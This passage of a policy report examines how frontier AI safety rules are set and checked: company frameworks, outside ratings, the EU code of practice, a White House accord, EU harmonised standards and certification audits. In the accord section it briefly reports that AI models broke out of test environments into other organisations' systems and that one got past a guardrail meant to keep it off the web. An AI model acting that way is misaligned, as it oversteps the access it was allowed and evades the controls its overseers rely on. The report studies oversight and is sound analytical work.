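OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds look similar, but they could classify the same model differently. A model that helped a novice make a pathogen, but not spread it, would cross OpenAI's threshold and arguably not Anthropic's. OpenAI also compares each model with a fixed 2021 baseline, which avoids overlooking risk that builds up across releases. If a company compares each model with whatever is already on the market, every release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps growing.

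Neither company had decided what safeguards would be adequate at the higher threshold. Both frameworks also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor went ahead without comparable safeguards. This exception is understandable, since a firm that stops alone may expect to lose ground, but it means the least careful developer can lead others to weaken their rules.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy and weakened its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that pausing while others continued wouldn't make the world safer. That may be right, but Anthropic could change the promise without anyone else's agreement.

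### Low marks from outside raters

Two nonprofits published ratings in 2025 that covered AI companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of experts to grade companies on six subjects, including their frameworks. The panel used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. SaferAI scored the frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

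| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | D | 18% |

The two organisations agree on the leaders but disagree on whether Google DeepMind or Meta comes next, which isn't surprising since they measured different things. Both rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive developer could score badly. SaferAI also credits companies for promises whether or not they keep them. The grades predate Anthropic's new policy, so they are a poor guide to the frameworks now in force.

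Late in 2025 SaferAI extended its work to 12 companies and 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. But SaferAI estimates that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices already in its competitors' frameworks, so unsettled science can't explain that part of the shortfall. SaferAI also found that companies almost never state a numerical risk tolerance, a weakness they share with the ISO and NIST documents.

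### Guidance from industry and government

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the Forum published technical reports on thresholds, capability tests, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The reports give companies a shared vocabulary and describe the options members consider reasonable. They don't set minimum requirements, and the Forum doesn't check whether members follow them.

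Government institutes have been somewhat more demanding. In draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, revised in January 2025, NIST asks developers to anticipate misuse, protect models from theft, measure the risk and delay release until they have dealt with it. In its 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards, UK AISI asks developers to write down what their safeguards must achieve, collect evidence on whether they do, and explain why that evidence is enough. An outsider could check an argument in that form, or at least see where it was weak.

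Neither institute can make a company follow its advice, and sharing models with the government before launch is also voluntary. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the June order on AI security lets developers give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but gives the government no authority to block a launch.

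### The EU code of practice

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in putting company frameworks under outside supervision. Independent experts drafted it over several rounds with nearly 1,000 participants. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models and covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

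Companies that sign this chapter agree to write a safety framework, define measurable risk tiers and decide in advance which tier is unacceptable. They send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model and normally bring in independent evaluators. They also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has disrupted critical infrastructure.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's entire code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, so a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way.

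Under the code, each company still chooses its own risk tiers, much as the two medical advice companies chose their own limits on missed emergencies. But the AI Office sees the choice and the reasoning and can challenge both, and under the Act the Commission can fine providers that break their obligations.

### The White House accord

The American counterpart is much shorter. On 29 September 2026, the day of the renaming order, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The company signatories were chief executives Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Sundar Pichai (Google), and OpenAI's president,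 Greg Brockman. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that nearly two dozen technology leaders attended. One of them was Jeff Bezos of Amazon, which did not sign.

Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will check it too, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they weren't meant to reach. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links such break-ins to recent disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments,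 and Meta and OpenAI had also reported incidents during testing.

The reported text sets no capability threshold and no test result that would stop a release. In that respect it requires less than the companies' own frameworks did in 2025. The outside auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully approve a weak control that works as designed.

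The six companies, several of them direct competitors, agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices as models improve. Elsewhere, a committee with public procedures does this work. The commitment doesn't mention consumers, researchers or smaller developers.

The accord is voluntary but leaves open the possibility of making these steps law. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Leading developers already had several of these guardrails, and the model behind the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had got past one that OpenAI built to keep it off the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

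The accord came without dates. The companies agreed some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same January date, each will "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance, in the wording that The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes.

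Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The sequence is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check.

### Who may audit, and against what

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's main gap is that it does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them. It could also accept a scope so narrow that it excludes the largest risks, and customers might still read a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties, use defined criteria and submit their work to independent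 review. The gap is real, although Schellman sells accredited audits and would benefit from strict rules on qualifications.

Private firms have begun to supply criteria for AI safety audits. In 2025 the startup AIUC released a framework called AIUC-1, which, according to Deutscher, drew on advice from several AI companies and more than 250 executives at Fortune 500 firms. AIUC and the American accountants' institute, AICPA, now offer certification against it alongside SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security and related controls. The package includes quarterly retesting of AI agents, which suits the technology better than a certificate that lasts for years. But it is aimed at companies that sell or use agents, and passing wouldn't show whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

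### Measured against the rules for consensus bodies

None of these texts would qualify as a voluntary consensus standard under US federal policy, but some come much closer than others. The table compares each text with the five attributes in OMB's circular.

| Source of rules | Openness | Balance | Due process | Appeals | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | Public can read it but not vote | None | Company's own procedure | None for outsiders | Not needed |
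| Frontier Model Forum reports | Members write them | AI developers only | Little that outsiders can use | None for outsiders | Among members |
| NIST and UK AISI guidance | NIST takes public comments; UK AISI's process is less formal | Depends on whom the agency hears | Partial | No formal route | Not needed; the agency decides |
| EU code of practice | Wide participation | Broad, though developers also had separate workshops with the drafters | Several drafts with comments | No formal route | Not needed; the expert chairs decided |
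| White House accord | By invitation | Six companies and the administration | None published | None | Among signatories |

The EU code does best, but its drafters didn't need the participants' agreement, which helped them finish in under a year. A consensus committee would have had to persuade the developers who disliked outside evaluation or drop the requirement for it.

A rule can score poorly on these attributes and still have good content. A company acting alone can adopt a stricter rule than any committee would accept, as Anthropic arguably did with its early policy. But the attributes provide some protection against a rule that suits only the people who wrote it.

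### Speed, expertise and self-interest

The companies agreed on dates about nine weeks after signing the accord, while SC 42 took 40 months to write ISO/IEC 42001. The comparison makes the accord look faster than it was, because in December the companies mostly agreed on a date for having standards. Still, a developer can rewrite a failing safeguard in days. Developers also know their unreleased models better than anyone else, and some of what they know about biological weapons should not appear in a public draft.

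This makes the informal route well suited to methods. If engineers find a better way to draw out a model's hidden abilities, other laboratories should be able to use it next month. The route is less suited to deciding how much risk the public should bear, because the company makes that decision and a strict answer delays its own sales.

Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the safety staff lacked authority more than knowledge, and an internal team of the kind the accord requires would not have been enough on its own. A board committee that hears directly from the team might help, provided its members are willing to delay a profitable product.

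Defenders of self-regulation can reply that public promises create pressure even without a regulator. Journalists and raters noticed when Anthropic weakened its policy, which they could do only because the policy was public. This pressure is useful, but it works less well on private matters such as the scope of an audit, and the published accounts of the accord mention no duty to release the auditors' findings.

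### Passing the practice to a standards body

The EU's AI Act has the most definite plan for a handover. It lets companies rely on the code of practice only until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, the 2024 paper that criticised ISO's five-year review cycle, proposed that government institutes bring frontier safety work into international standards. It suggested starting with various groups of countries, some including China.

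JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, also has a faster procedure that lets approved outside organisations submit a finished specification directly for a vote. SPDX, a format for listing software components, became ISO/IEC 5962 this way in 2021. The Forum's reports aren't ready for this procedure because they mostly describe options, and a specification has to state requirements that someone can check.

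The closest work within SC 42 is its new project on red-teaming. As reported, the accord's provision on standards includes no promise to send the results to SC 42, NIST or anyone else.

This material would also fit badly with existing standards if a committee did receive it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that emerging practice for frontier models may even undermine established risk management. Company thresholds describe what a model can do, while ISO/IEC Guide 51 starts from harm to people. The easiest parts to hand over are therefore those that avoid this conflict, such as how to report a capability test, what an incident report should contain and which commercial ties an auditor must disclose. The companies could submit drafts on all three without agreeing on any thresholds.

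## Europe's attempt to write AI standards to a legal deadline

Developers of frontier models mostly write their own safety rules, and few laws specify what those rules must include. The European Union instead started with a binding law, the AI Act, and asked a standards committee to work out the technical details before the law's main duties took effect. The committee was late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed those duties. By early December 2026, companies appeared to have a standard with legal force in only one of the ten areas for which the EU had requested standards.

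### From a legal duty to a presumption

The AI Act has detailed rules for systems it calls high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. It gives most of the duties to providers, the companies that put these systems on the market. A hiring tool must have an appropriate level of accuracy, keep logs and let a person oversee it, but the Act doesn't say what level of accuracy is appropriate. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to help with that. The process has five steps:

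1. The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that names the legal duties to cover and sets a deadline.
2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Each one has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act.
3. Consultants appointed by the Commission check the match, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
4. The Commission reviews the finished text. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
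5. Providers that follow the cited standard get a "presumption of conformity" with the duties that the standard covers.

The legal effect comes from the citation, not the standard itself, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. A provider with the presumption can point to a shared method instead of defending every detail of its own. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, who would have to show that the system breaks the law. The provider still has to comply, so an authority with good evidence that a hiring tool discriminates could act.

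Providers can also comply in other ways. The October 2025 draft of the quality-management standard EN 18286 lets a provider use harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. For example, a maker of fall detectors could base its method on a detailed risk assessment. Part of the draft appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard's entry in the online catalogue of the retailer iTeh.

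### When a standard is late or inadequate

If the duties apply before the Commission has cited a standard, each provider has to devise its own evidence of compliance, and authorities have to judge evidence in many forms. This probably hurts small firms most, because they spread the legal costs over fewer products. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations, including Mistral and Helsing, for *European AI Standards*, when companies had only draft standards to prepare with.

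If a finished standard is inadequate, the Commission can cite only parts of it or refuse to cite it at all. Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies turn down its request, miss the deadline, or deliver something that doesn't fit the request or doesn't adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission can do this only if no suitable standard has already been cited or is expected soon.

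Following a common specification gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. But a provider that doesn't follow a common specification has to show that its own solution is at least as good, so companies are under more pressure to follow common specifications than standards.

When JTC 21 ran late, the Commission extended the deadline and then proposed postponing the duties, rather than using its power to write the specifications itself. That is understandable, because the power is more useful when a committee is stalling than when it doesn't know the answer. Commission staff trying to write a test for robustness would have faced the same gaps in the science, probably with fewer engineers.

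### How the deadlines slipped

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, due by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| Spring 2025 | A replacement request moves the deadline to August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt a shortcut for late drafts |
| Late 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the high-risk duties |
| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve EN 18286 |
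| July 2026 | The law postponing the duties takes effect |
| October 2026 | The Official Journal cites EN 18286 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover |

The first deadline, April 2025 according to the Council of the EU slides, was very optimistic. It allowed 23 months to cover ten areas, while SC 42 needed 40 months to write ISO/IEC 42001 alone. The EU published the final Act 14 months after the request, so JTC 21 spent more than half of the 23 months working from a law that could still change.

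Even if JTC 21 had met the replacement deadline, the timing would have been awkward for companies, because the first high-risk duties were due to begin that month. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, said the standards had to come before the Act applied, according to the standards writer Adam Leon Smith.

The Commission first proposed to start the high-risk duties only once standards and other support were available, as ETUC reported in December 2025. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets dates instead. It delays the duties for listed uses by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months. The law took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

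Fixed dates give committee members better incentives. If the duties had depended on the standards, a company that wanted more time could have got it by prolonging arguments in JTC 21. But with fixed dates, the duties could again take effect before the standards are ready.

The preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union cites late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It also cites delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessing systems, so finishing the standards on time would not have solved the whole problem.

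### What exists in December 2026

Sources give several dates for EN 18286, partly because they record different steps. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) puts the approval in June, and the catalogue entry shows the vote closing on 11 June. BSI, Britain's national standards body, announced its edition on 23 July in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the European publication a week later.

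Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption to 12 July, which doesn't match CEN-CENELEC's account. It dates the citation in the Official Journal to 14 October, five days before the Commission announcement that Ingenieros.es reported.

BSI said in July that the standard already provided a presumption of conformity. That was nearly three months too early, although the presumption will have little legal use until the duties begin in December 2027.

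The Commission's request covers ten areas, and several of them share a draft. EN 18286 appears to be the only requested standard that the Official Journal had cited by early December.

| Requested area | Article of the Act | Main document | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft, not cited |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | Standards on datasets and bias | Draft, not cited |
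| Record-keeping | 12 | AI trustworthiness framework | Draft, not cited |
| Transparency | 13 | AI trustworthiness framework | Draft, not cited |
| Human oversight | 14 | AI trustworthiness framework | Draft, not cited |
| Accuracy | 15 | AI trustworthiness framework | Draft, not cited |
| Robustness | 15 | AI trustworthiness framework | Draft, not cited |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Cybersecurity standard | Draft, not cited |
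| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Conformity assessment framework | Draft, not cited |

The exact stage of each draft is less certain. An undated sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, issued after EN 18286 came out, lists the risk-management standard and the first part of the trustworthiness framework as still in development. It also gives a total of 18 published JTC 21 standards, but this is a misleading measure of progress on the Act because it includes technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

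CEN-CENELEC overstated the effect of EN 18286 when it announced in July that the standard "changes everything". The standard covers the provider's quality-management system, meaning the policies and procedures it uses to comply with the Act. It doesn't give a presumption that the product is accurate, robust or secure. Under the October 2025 draft, providers are to plan how they will meet the Act's requirements in those areas and can use harmonised standards as one way to do so, but those standards don't exist yet.

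### Why ISO and IEC standards were not enough

JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting more international standards, which the EU prefers to use where they fit. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, explains why many of them didn't fit. The brief doesn't necessarily represent the Commission's views, but the Commission later came to a similar conclusion about ISO/IEC 42001.

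The JRC's main complaint was that international standards work on AI tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using it, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a bank whose credit model wrongly rejects applicants from one district may lose very little money, while thousands of people lose access to loans.

The JRC also wanted standards to cover not just the company but the AI system itself, from the first idea to monitoring after sale, and to require tests to show that safeguards work. Many international standards didn't cover generative AI, although a high-risk product may contain a generative model. General-purpose models are outside the request, and the separate code of practice covers their providers.

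The JRC's other important criterion was that someone should be able to check whether a provider has met the requirements. A standard that only gives advice can't give a presumption of conformity, which rules out ISO/IEC 23894 in its current form. The JRC also warned that a long list of vague requirements would be "highly counterproductive".

These criteria are in tension because the JRC also wanted most requirements to apply across industries. It accepted that a general standard may not be able to set accuracy measures and thresholds for every system, so it would make each provider show that the ones it chose were appropriate. This is better than leaving the choice unexplained, but an auditor can more easily check that a justification exists than that it is right.

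### The same clause in two standards

Under clause 4.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, a company must identify who has an interest in its AI management system and what they require, then decide which of those requirements the system will address. Under clause 4.2 of the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the provider must instead determine and regularly review the regulatory requirements that its AI systems must meet. According to a note in the draft, these include at least the Act's essential requirements, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy. The published version may number or word the clause differently.

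Under ISO/IEC 42001, company B, whose medical advice service may miss up to 10% of emergencies, could record that patients want a lower limit and decide not to act on that. The Act probably covers its service, because emergency patient triage is on the list of high-risk uses. If so, the European clause would not let the company leave accuracy out.

Company B could still defend its 10% limit, because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and the draft's clause on regulatory requirements adds no number. But it would have to argue in terms of harm to people, because the draft defines risk much as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does and counts interference with fundamental rights as harm. In the draft, "quality" means compliance with the law, so customer satisfaction wouldn't support the limit.

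The draft is less firm about involving the people affected. According to a note, checks on risks to fundamental rights "can include" consulting those people, testing in real conditions and review by independent experts. Bisconti and Galisai explain that standards use "shall" for a requirement and "can" only for a possibility. The annex on consultation is informative, so it adds no requirements either. JTC 21 therefore adopted the Act's concern for people but left providers considerable freedom in how to find out what those people think.

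### Turning "robustness" into a test

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. For a medical advice service, these might include spelling mistakes, missing details or symptoms described in a patient's second language. A test needs a list of such disturbances, a way to decide how severe to make each one, and a limit on how far the service's performance may drop.

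Suppose the service catches 95% of emergencies when patients describe their symptoms clearly. It catches 94% when the descriptions contain typing errors, 93% when they leave out a detail and 86% when patients write in a second language. The losses are 1, 2 and 9 percentage points, an average of 4. The service would pass a standard that allowed an average loss of 5 points, but it would fail one that allowed a loss of no more than 5 points on any one disturbance, because it loses 9 when patients write in a second language.

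Statistics can't show which rule is right. With an average, good results for most patients can hide a bad result for a minority, while a limit on each disturbance could keep a service that helps most people off the market. The Act's wording doesn't resolve the choice either, because a provider can almost always make a system slightly more resilient by spending more, and someone has to decide when the provider has done enough.

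A more technical problem is that a model's answers to the same question can vary randomly. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard shouldn't demand identical answers. Laboratories would first fix the software version and the source of randomness to get a baseline, then vary the conditions in controlled ways and report how much the results changed between runs and between computers. Two laboratories could then check whether their results agreed within a stated margin.

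That would help laboratories compare results, but it would not set pass marks, which Bisconti and Galisai would leave to standards for particular industries. A general standard would describe the families of tests. A medical standard would set the minimum share of true emergencies that a system must catch and the minimum share of other cases it must correctly rule out. A railway standard could use the same tests with different limits.

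This division of work is sensible, since doctors know more than a general AI committee about which mistakes are tolerable. But providers won't know what result they need until another round of standards is written. The JRC expected general standards to set conditions for testing and criteria for choosing measures, so the first European standard on robustness will probably leave providers to set much of the limit themselves.

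### Why the standards were late

Immature science plausibly explains part of the delay, since many AI tests still give inconsistent results when different people run them. The order in which the drafts advanced supports this explanation. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the quality-management draft reached public enquiry first, with risk management expected to follow and the remaining standards after that. Of these standards, quality management depends least on measuring how an AI system behaves.

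But even the quality-management standard, EN 18286, was more than a year late. CEN and CENELEC approved it about 37 months after the original request. A committee doesn't need a reliable robustness test to require providers to keep records or report serious incidents, so other causes must have contributed to the delay too.

The search for consensus was one reason the work took time. The JRC reported in 2024 that the experts often struggled to agree on which new projects the Act required and what each should cover, before they could settle the wording. Two drafts that went to internal ballots in June 2025 drew many comments, according to ETUC's *STAND Newsletter August 2025* (2025), and the committee had to hold meetings to resolve them. Some of this work presumably improved the text.

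Some of those disagreements were probably about values. Product-safety engineers have long experience of estimating the chance that a machine will injure someone, but much less of judging how serious an interference with privacy is. The JRC described including fundamental rights in risk management as new for AI standards. Legislators had also left open questions of value, such as how much accuracy or resilience is enough, and passed them to a technical committee. The evidence that this slowed the work is indirect, and nobody has measured how much time such arguments took.

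Europe's shortage of experts seems to have been partly a shortage of experience. JTC 21 attracted hundreds of people, but its secretary told governments that many had never drafted a standard. Newcomers can broaden the debate but also slow it down. Funding is also limited. The Commission says its StandICT fellowships have paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts, or roughly €8,000 each, for work on digital standards in general, not only AI.

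The timetable caused much of the delay. Even an experienced committee working from settled science would have struggled to finish standards in ten areas in 23 months while legislators were changing the law. The delays are therefore weaker evidence against consensus standards in general than against setting a legal deadline without checking how long such standards usually take.

### The October 2025 shortcut

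The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October 2025 and decided to try to make up some of the lost time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before sending them to the working groups for information and final comments. Second, a draft that then won enough support at public enquiry could skip the formal vote.

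Standards bodies often skip that vote when an enquiry leads to no technical changes. The more serious concession is that, if a draft skips the vote, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version rather than the one it is about to publish.

This greatly weakens the public's best chance to change the text. A patients' group might point out during the enquiry that a robustness clause allows a high average to hide poor results for second-language speakers. If enough national bodies vote yes anyway, CEN and CENELEC could publish the clause unchanged. Once the Commission cited the standard, providers could rely on it until a revised version replaced it, which might take years given how long the first version took.

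The small drafting group is another concern because the people who write the final text have more influence than those who can only comment on it. Outsiders can't easily check whether such a group is balanced while the experts' affiliations remain private. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

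CEN and CENELEC say the measures are temporary and keep the process open, because working groups and the public still see every draft. They also promise to start on the next version immediately after publication. They defend the process's inclusiveness at some length, which suggests that they expected criticism or had already received it. Their defence is partly convincing, because a small group can fix inconsistent wording much faster than a large committee, and the Commission can still refuse to cite a poor standard.

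EN 18286 seems to have gone through a formal vote, since iTeh's catalogue lists one closing in June 2026. The case for skipping the vote on later drafts is weaker now, because CEN and CENELEC adopted that shortcut when the first high-risk duties were ten months away, and the Digital Omnibus has since delayed those duties by 16 months. Providers need part of that time to prepare, but JTC 21 could use some of it to resolve serious objections before publication.

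## How AI standards are adopted and whether they work

A provider that follows EN 18286 will gain a legal advantage once the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. Companies in the United States mostly use AI standards for other reasons. A customer may want a certificate, an insurer may ask about safeguards, or a state law may require a developer to explain how it uses standards. The best evidence on whether using standards reduces harm comes from factories, not AI companies.

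### How a company gets a certificate

ISO and IEC write ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems, but they don't certify anyone. That job falls to a chain of other organisations:

1. An accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, checks that a certifier is competent and impartial.
2. The certifier audits the company in two stages. Its auditors read the documents to see whether the company is ready, then interview staff and examine records to see whether people do what the documents describe.
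3. The company corrects any serious failures, and the certifier issues a certificate for a stated scope.
4. The certifier returns at least once a year for a smaller audit. After three years the company needs a fuller one to renew the certificate.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate from Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB. Accreditation is optional, so an unaccredited certifier can issue a certificate that looks much the same. Even when the certifier is accredited, the company being certified chooses and pays it.

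ISO/IEC 42006, which SC 42 published in July 2025, is meant to make ISO/IEC 42001 audits more consistent. It adds AI rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Certifiers must use auditors who understand AI and its risks, and must allow enough time for the size and complexity of the company's AI work. The general standard already bars a certifier from consulting on a management system it will audit. Certifiers had been selling ISO/IEC 42001 audits for more than a year before the AI rules came out, so the earliest certificates may rest on less consistent audits.

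### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the activities in its scope. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 that covered four of its services, so customers could not rely on it for any others. A company with ten AI products can certify its management of only the safest one and display the logo on its home page, and few visitors will check the scope.

Within that scope, the auditors examine how the company manages AI and don't normally test the model themselves, so company B could pass despite missing 84 of 1,000 emergencies. Such an audit can establish that a developer has a procedure for incidents without establishing that its models won't cause any. Anthropic's later reports of break-ins by its models therefore don't mean that Schellman's audit was poor.

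A certificate at least shows that an outsider looked at the company's records, a check that most AI companies' public promises lack. But the standard is less than three years old, so no certificate has completed its three-year cycle, and it is too early to know how many companies will keep up the work after the first audit.

### Claimed, partial and audited use

Adoption figures are easy to misread because they measure different things. A manager may say in a survey that the company uses a standard when it follows only part of it, and only an audit can show which part. This problem is worst for the AI RMF, because users can adopt as few of its subcategories as they like.

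The annual ISO Survey counts valid certificates, so it measures audited use, but it depends on certifiers to supply the data. Its total for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, fell from about 1.27 million certificates for 2022 to about 0.84 million for 2023, largely because data from China were missing. A sudden rise or fall in ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could likewise reflect a change in reporting rather than in use. The count also gives the same weight to a certificate for one small office as to one for most of a multinational company.

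Opinion surveys are weaker evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one in five surveyed businesses claimed a mature model for governing autonomous agents, while nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. The paper infers that insurers are too optimistic. That may be right, but the two surveys asked different people about different things, and a company could manage its AI adequately without having a mature system for agents. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup behind the AIUC-1 framework, and the company benefits if insurers and their clients conclude that they need more auditing. Surveys from consultancies and sellers of compliance software deserve the same caution.

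Federal agencies face more outside scrutiny. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025, in *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). That count doesn't show how many agencies use the AI RMF. GAO's findings on how agencies carry out such requirements are discouraging. In 2023 it found about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in agencies' inventories. Some inventories were incomplete or inaccurate, and an agency can't assess the risks of a system it hasn't listed. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and by July 2025 three agencies had carried out a total of four.

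*DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (GAO, 2024) came closer to auditing risk management itself by examining the AI risk assessments that federal agencies had written for sectors such as energy and water. None fully evaluated the level of risk, because none combined the size of a possible harm with its probability. A survey that asked only whether the agencies had assessed their AI risks could have missed this omission.

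### Contracts and federal purchasing

A voluntary standard becomes binding when a contract requires it. A bank that buys hiring software can require the supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and can end the contract if the certificate lapses. One large customer may be enough to make a small supplier seek certification, but a small customer of a frontier developer usually has to accept the developer's terms.

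The federal government, the largest customer, has begun to ask AI suppliers for specific documents. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, agencies must obtain model and system cards under an OMB memorandum from December 2025. The cards cover training, measures against risk, and benchmark scores for accuracy and bias. Suppliers also have to provide user guides and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

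This may change practice faster than NIST's draft documentation standard, whose base template for models leaves evaluation results optional, because a company that wants federal business has to supply them. But the memorandum is meant to keep political bias out of federal AI, so it gives suppliers little reason to disclose tests for dangerous capabilities. It also calls for bias scores, but bias benchmarks often rank models in conflicting ways, so a supplier can choose the one on which its model looks best unless the agency knows enough to object.

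### What insurers could do

Most insurance for AI agents is accidental. Trout and colleagues call it "silent coverage", meaning that existing cyber and liability policies may pay for damage caused by an agent even though the insurer never considered or charged for that risk. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, which leaves their clients to bear the losses.

The report recommends that insurers consider which standards an applicant has passed an audit for, and use the audit report to speed up their own checks. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, could encourage this and perhaps make some standards a condition of cover. A good precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

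Insurers would be useful judges of AI standards because they lose money if they rely on a certificate that doesn't predict fewer claims, while certifiers are paid either way. Insurers could also pool their claims data and compare certified with uncertified clients, which would provide some of the evidence on harm that standards bodies don't collect.

Insurance claims might not provide useful evidence for years, and by then AI might have changed too much for the results to apply. Trout and colleagues therefore propose that insurers also base prices on tests of how AI systems perform, but this would expose insurers to all the problems of AI measurement. Three model providers also account for more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one widely used model could hit thousands of insured companies on the same day. Their certificates would do little to limit the total loss, because each certificate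 covers how one company manages its own AI. Most of this is still a proposal for what insurers should do.

### What five state laws ask for

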